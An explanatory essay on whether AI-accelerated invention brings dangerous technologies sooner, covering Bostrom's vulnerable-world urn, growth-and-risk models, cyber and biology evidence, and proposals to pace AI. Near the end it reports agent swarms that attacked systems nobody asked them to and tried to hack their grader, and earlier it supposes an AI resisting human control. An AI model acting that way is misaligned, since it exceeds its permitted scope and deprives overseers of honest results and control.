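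## How faster invention could bring dangerous technologies sooner

An acceleration could do serious harm long before it showed up in productivity figures, because a single new technology might cause a catastrophe. Progress fast enough to produce a century's worth of medicines in a decade would probably produce a century's worth of weapons too. How worrying that is depends on whether any invention could destroy a civilisation, and on whether reaching it sooner would be worse.

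### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

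Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines a world where physics had turned out differently and anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed every piece of glass, and if they had banned nuclear physics, someone would have rediscovered the method. Even in his optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed.

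The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

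Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do it | An arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
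| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors wrongly judge it worth the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

For the first type, a weapon that is harder to build can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a disease that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide.

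The last type is less far-fetched than it may seem, because experts have made large errors about dangerous experiments. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

### Whether the urn contains a black ball

Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The good record so far provides limited reassurance. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls representing important inventions, none of them black, and had no idea beforehand how common black balls were. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next ball is black is about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about one half.

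That rule initially assumes that every possible share of black balls is equally likely, which is very pessimistic. Someone who initially thought black balls were probably rare or absent would get a much lower figure. The record shows that black balls aren't common, but any more precise estimate depends mostly on one's initial beliefs.

The story about easy nuclear bombs shows only that a black ball is conceivable. Biology provides a more realistic candidate, because organisms already copy themselves. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) describes how the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain in 1966. Safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion, and any damage would have started where the bombs fell. A self-replicating biological weapon could spread far beyond the point of release.

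The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a black ball would be invented. One could lie 1,000 years ahead at today's pace. A decade that contained a century of progress would bring it 90 years closer, leaving it centuries away. The argument about AI therefore depends on a stronger claim than Bostrom's, that something close to a black ball lies within the next century or so of ordinary progress.

### More danger or the same danger sooner

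In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objects that faster invention might only bring the same technologies sooner. If each of the next 100 major inventions has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 9.5% whether they take a century or a decade, because the yearly risk over the decade is ten times as high but lasts a tenth as long.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express this objection as a formula in which the yearly risk, for a given technology and safety policy, is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The table applies the formula to a series of inventions that would carry a total risk of 10% at the old speed.

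| ζ | Yearly risk at ten times the speed | Total risk from the same inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times as high | 3% |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 10% |
| 1.5 | About 32 times as high | 28% |
| 2 | 100 times as high | 65% |

The objection is right if ζ is exactly 1. A higher value means that ten inventions arriving together are more dangerous than ten arriving in turn, perhaps because they compete for the attention of the same regulators and scientists. A lower value is also possible, for example because a system that monitors sewage for new diseases can watch over ten risky experiments as easily as one. The dispute is about the value of ζ, which nobody has measured, so the theory does not settle it.

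Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally expect faster growth to make long-term survival more likely, partly because rich societies spend more on safety. But they give an example in which faster technological progress leads to catastrophe. In this example, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, so the danger from any given level of technology falls with the square of time. If technology improves slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive indefinitely. If it improves faster, the yearly risk may still fall, but so slowly that a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

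This resembles the fear about AI, in which the safeguards are human institutions that don't speed up when invention does. But the example is too pessimistic in assuming that safeguards gain nothing from faster invention, since AI can also help design vaccines and secure software.

Even if the total risk stayed the same, its timing would matter to people alive now. At one major invention a year, someone with 40 years to live would face 40 of the 100 inventions and a risk of about 4%. If all 100 arrived within a decade, the same person would face the full 9.5%, and their great-grandchildren would face correspondingly less.

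### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

One reason to think ζ is above 1 is that people don't think faster when technology advances faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

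Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In a variant of the thought experiment, technology changes at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the time to understand the same changes.

The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because faster invention wouldn't shorten the confrontation itself. Ships would still take days to reach Cuba, and both sides would have just as long to talk. Faster invention would mainly shorten the time between crises, when governments learn how to manage a new weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and both sides didn't have forces that could survive a first strike until the mid-1960s. Strategists credit those forces with making the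 Cold War more stable. At ten times the speed, the American monopoly would have lasted five months, and the most unstable period about two years.

Tenfold faster progress seems safer in one respect, since a dangerous period that would have lasted twenty years would last two. But the submarines and missiles that brought stability were inventions and could arrive faster, while treaties, hotlines and trust between officials depend on people and might not. Fixed procedures would also cause longer delays relative to the pace of progress. The US drug regulator must give 15 days' notice before an advisory meeting, and in that time technology would advance as much as it now does in 150 days.

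AI advisers could help by explaining new developments, predicting an opponent's response or drafting agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this help to be significant but think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They also say they are not arguing that a faster pace would be worse overall.

### Why harm may arrive before the benefits

Charles Jones gives another reason for concern that applies even if the economic boom is slow to arrive. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve, but a single broken link can make the whole chain useless, as when the failure of a $25 rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

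Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising the model Jones built with Tonetti, says the slow arrival of explosive growth may be good news because humanity might have 75 years to deal with AI's dangers. Jones at first found the delay comforting too. He then realised that an attacker doesn't have to wait for AI to master every task, as he explains in an interview presented by McDowell (2026) for Stanford's business school. An AI that could program better than any person might be able to shut down an electricity grid or erase bank balances, even if robots still couldn't fix a kitchen sink. Jones says he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

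Jones's argument works best for attacks that take place entirely on computers. Many other attacks require a chain of steps, so weak links can slow them just as they slow the benefits of AI. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires physical work in a laboratory, and failure at one essential step can stop the whole project. Even if AI made every other step trivial, the attacker would still be stuck on that one, just as a drug company would still have to wait for its trials.

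Real economies also have spare links. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, the security expert distinguishes random faults, such as a digger cutting a cable, which redundancy protects against, from attacks by an intelligent opponent. If two independent systems each fail 1% of the time, both fail together only 0.01% of the time, but an attacker who finds a flaw common to both can disable them at once. Geer is most concerned about failures that cascade from one system to the next and about essential services with no substitute, such as the system that translates website names into addresses. Jones's chain describes those services well but exaggerates how fragile much of the economy is.

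### What faster research might produce

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. The first possible cause they list is biological weapons. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and they think an engineered disease could be worse. Faster progress in biology would reduce the skill and money needed to make one.

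Research that could make viruses more harmful also produces treatments. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's response to COVID, says that only "a very small tweak" separates gene therapy from making a virus more harmful. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. Axios also reports that experts strongly disagree about the size of the risk.

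Drone swarms are closer to existing technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. But someone would still have to manufacture billions of them and get them to their targets, so for now the danger comes more from states or very large companies than from lone attackers. An industrial explosion would make the manufacturing much easier. It could also let states build far larger nuclear arsenals, which would require no new invention.

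Nanotechnology is the most speculative of these technologies. One form, atomically precise manufacturing, would assemble objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could make medicines and computer chips, and possibly machines that copy themselves and have no natural enemies. Living cells already build proteins this way, so some version is physically possible. This doesn't show that engineers could build a general-purpose version within a century of progress.

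Peaceful technologies can be dangerous too. If fusion power stations generated half as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Energy use growing by 30% a year would reach this level in a little over 30 years. Each power station would add only slightly to the problem, which fits Bostrom's type 2b.

AI itself may be one of these dangerous technologies. Jones compares its arrival to discovering an alien spaceship near Pluto, heading for Earth. People would be excited at first, and then worried about meeting something more capable than themselves. An AI system with goals of its own might resist human control even if nobody used it maliciously.

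Nobody can list inventions that haven't been thought of yet. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. The episode is a reason to distrust confident lists of future weapons, but it doesn't show how many similar surprises to expect.

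### What attackers have gained from AI so far

The best experimental evidence in biology is reassuring. In a trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 AI models did not significantly help with laboratory tasks. Novices matter most for Bostrom's type 1, in which destruction becomes possible for almost anyone. The result supports the view that a lack of practical skill still limits attackers. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models are now well over a year old.

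Cryptography gives more reason for concern. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to remain secure against quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

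HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery helped defenders avoid adopting a flawed standard. The same discovery would have been much more dangerous if a criminal had made it ten years later, with HAWK protecting software updates around the world.

In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break those standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

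Ordinary cyberattacks have already become more common. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were less severe than the devastating AI-enabled cyberattack that Small Wars Journal (2026) calls arguably the most pressing threat today.

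Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, but the count doesn't show how large a part, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports.

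The lack of novelty is only partly reassuring. In Bostrom's terms, AI has made an old grey ball darker by letting more people use a known method more often. A harm that was tolerable when it took skill may become much less so when it is easy to cause. On the other hand, defences against known attacks already exist, and organisations can adopt them now.

### Whether defence speeds up equally

AI can find a flaw as easily for a defender as for an attacker, but the defender also has to fix it everywhere. If researchers find six serious flaws a year in a widely used program, and its users take 60 days to install each repair, then on average about one known flaw is open to attack at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 60 a year and users install repairs no faster, the average rises to about ten.

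This problem may be temporary. If defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones, few flaws will eventually remain, and the program will be safer than before. AI could also install and test the repairs. However, the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organisations are rushing to repair flaws that AI has found, which can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such repairs.

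Encryption is harder to replace than a single program, because devices that communicate have to change together. In the week of the lattice papers, US officials urged a faster move to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about methods now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But no later fix can protect messages that someone has already copied, which can be read if the old encryption fails.

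In biology, defence depends even more on physical work. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver billions of doses. An attacker has to do laboratory work too, though on a far smaller scale. Protection that works against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air or stockpiles of masks, can be in place before anyone knows what the next threat will be. How well it works depends on how early governments start, and AI can't make up for years of inaction.

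Better defences against some weapons could be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a nuclear-armed country that develops an effective missile shield. That country could then attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that learned of the shield before it was finished might feel pressure to strike first. The two governments would have time to negotiate if the shield took 20 years to build, but if AI shortened the work to two years, the rival might have only months between learning of the shield and losing its ability to retaliate.

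## Whether to slow down, speed up or reorder invention

If governments slowed research down to prepare for dangerous inventions, people would also wait longer for cures and higher incomes. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out when such benefits would justify a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone permanently richer but also carries a chance of killing everyone. A society that wants the greatest expected well-being should keep using the AI as long as:

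growth from AI > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A typical estimate for Americans is about $250,000, and each American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the cost is 6% of a year's consumption and society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

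Even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year, society should eventually stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When it should stop depends on s, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. If s is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If s is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

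The answers differ so much because consumption can improve life only up to a limit when s is above 1. Suppose death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6. If s is 2, even infinite consumption can't raise the score above 7, so Americans would risk losing 6 to gain at most 1. Poorer people have more to gain, and Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble. But if one country took the gamble, it would impose the risk of extinction on all the others.

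### Longer lives and future generations

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that society should accept for three rewards.

| s | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
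|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When s is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than even infinite wealth, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Jones discounts the future, so an average life of 100 years counts as 50 and one of 200 years as about 67. A one in four chance of losing all 67 leaves an expected 50, the same as without the AI.

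Discounting also means that people born centuries from now count for very little, although extinction would prevent them from ever living. When Jones uses a much lower discount rate, with s at 2, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But if the AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, partly because all future generations would live longer and partly because the population would grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets 50%.

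Both figures are based on the assumption that a society that refuses the AI will never achieve such long lives. If ordinary medicine would achieve them in 300 years, AI would only bring the benefit forward by that much. That gain is tiny compared with a future that might last a million years, and it would justify only a tiny risk of extinction.

Jones also acknowledges that comparing using AI now with never using it leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose s is 2, the AI would bring both 10% growth and doubled lifespans, and the risk of extinction is 20%. According to the table, society should use the AI. But under the same assumptions, waiting ten years would be better still if safety research lowered the risk to 17% or less. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least about a quarter of a percentage point. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses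 to Jones's model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Danger from time and danger from inventions

A society that stops is safe in Jones's models, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this isn't true if dangerous technologies already exist. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, a world that never invents anything else has a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, and will certainly suffer one eventually. They call this state risk, because it depends on the state of technology and how long a civilisation stays in that state. Transition risk comes from inventing something new, as in Bostrom's urn.

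For state risk, faster progress helps if it leads to a point where the danger ends. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 9.5% over a century, but only 1% if civilisation gets through the same stages in ten years. If the danger never fades, speed makes no difference, because a catastrophe is eventually certain either way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to fade as societies get richer. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies to consume more. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume to be safer. In an illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks about 25 years from now and then falls towards zero. Civilisation in this simulation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage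 points.

This requires s to be above 1. Otherwise people continue to want more consumption so strongly that they never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. It must also be possible to lower the risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

For a given safety policy, faster progress lowers transition risk only if ζ, the exponent that links yearly risk to the speed of invention, is below 1. The table combines state risk and transition risk for a century's worth of inventions. It assumes a state risk of 0.1% a year, a transition risk that totals about 2% at today's pace, and a ζ of 2.

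| Speed of invention | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 18% | 1% | 19% |
| Today's | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2 times | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 times | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 10 times | 1% | 22% | 23% |

In this example, doubling the speed of invention slightly lowers the total risk, while a tenfold acceleration nearly doubles it. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't show that a tenfold acceleration would be safe.

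Good policy can make rapid invention less dangerous, because some safeguards, like sewage monitoring, cover several inventions at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates this effect, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic results also assume that governments balance safety against consumption correctly. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that governments may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich their citizens are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer. An arms race could be such a failure.

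### Changing the order of inventions

These results mostly concern technology as a whole, but AI would speed up some fields much more than others. Suppose that at today's pace a protective technology is 15 years away and the weapon it guards against is 20 years away. If AI makes work on the weapon ten times as fast, the weapon arrives in two years. If work on the protection becomes only three times as fast because it requires new factories, the protection arrives in five years. The world would then face the weapon without protection for three years.

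Differential technology development means trying to bring forward technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it could guide how governments, charities and companies fund research and how governments regulate technology.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferably ones that don't give more power to a central authority. Sandberg describes an ancient precedent in *Differential Technology Development*. Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

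The most obvious difficulty is that much research is useful for both defence and attack. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that suppressing the dangerous ones would require "a total elimination of all technological progress". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, that period would fall to six months.

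Von Neumann's objection is strong against banning whole fields but weaker against funding particular defences. Research on how viruses enter cells can help both doctors and attackers, while filters that clean indoor air are of little use as a weapon. Governments could build the filters now without deciding which biology to forbid. Delaying a weapon briefly can also be enough if the protection against it is nearly ready.

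Competition between states makes it harder to delay technologies than to speed them up. A government can protect its own hospitals and power stations whatever its rivals do, but it may be worse off if it gives up a weapon that they go on to build. Some defences, such as missile shields, also threaten other countries. Differential development therefore works best for protection that doesn't make it easier to attack someone else.

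### Whether to slow AI itself

Slowing AI would delay many dangerous inventions without anyone having to identify them in advance. It would also delay protective inventions, so the case for it depends on what people could do with the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons for expanding the use of a new technology gradually: society can learn how dangerous the technology is, and it can develop safeguards before the harm becomes too large to manage. The limit on how fast use expands should adapt as people learn more.

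Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But current models show dangerous behaviour that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

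Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

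In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposes a full pause. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that stopping would sacrifice great benefits. The first objection is a good argument against a slowdown in one country with rivals close behind, but a country with a long lead could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could build such a lead and promise to share power and benefits with the others. They admit that it would be very hard to make the promise credible.

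A pause could also let chips accumulate. If companies stopped training larger models for a year while the supply of computing power tripled, they could resume with much larger training runs, and progress might then be faster than if they had never paused. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it uses up some of the possible software improvements while chips are still scarce. This might lower its peak speed, but it would leave less time to prepare.

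*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by a year might reduce total risk even if nobody can delay other dangerous technologies, because AI is probably the most dangerous single invention ahead. A delay of centuries would probably be unwise, since civilisation would face the other inventions without advanced AI's help.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company can do more to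 raise its rivals' safety standards.

### What to prepare beforehand

A slowdown would help only if people used the time well, and some work is better left to later AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing now for problems that will arrive before AI can help solve them, and for those where the chance to act will soon disappear.

| Task | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly later | AI will soon do it much faster |
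| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly later, though a few experts should start now | It will probably arrive late in the technology explosion |
| Preventing people from using AI to seize power | Now | Those who succeeded would control the more capable AI that came later |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons and space | Now | Today's precedents could last for decades |
| Agreeing to share power after superintelligence | Now | No country yet knows that it will win |
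| Letting officials use advanced AI | Now | Training staff and changing government rules takes time |

The agreement to share power would act as a kind of insurance. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make such a deal and may have no reason to keep an earlier one, so the agreement would need enforcement that the winner couldn't remove.

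Other preparations need less trust. Governments could agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each step might seem too small to justify a response. They could also spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, so that no single group controlled them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation takes so few resources that it would be worthwhile even if the explosion never came.

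### What companies and governments have done

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate the pace of development, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Six evaluators from METR have worked inside the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would accept such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

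In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). It continued smaller research projects. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model in research to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. He calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

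Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new model and let regulators block training or use if safety didn't keep up with capability. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except in safety work.

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, which by Ord's proof would rule out a literal singularity. But it wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be. If each were twice as good as the last, AI would still improve 16-fold in a year. Companies might also avoid the wait by making many smaller improvements.

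These proposals are not law. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve their chances, but President Trump could veto a bill. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

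The US government has taken some smaller steps. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports measures similar to having independent evaluators across the industry, and that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require any company to slow down.
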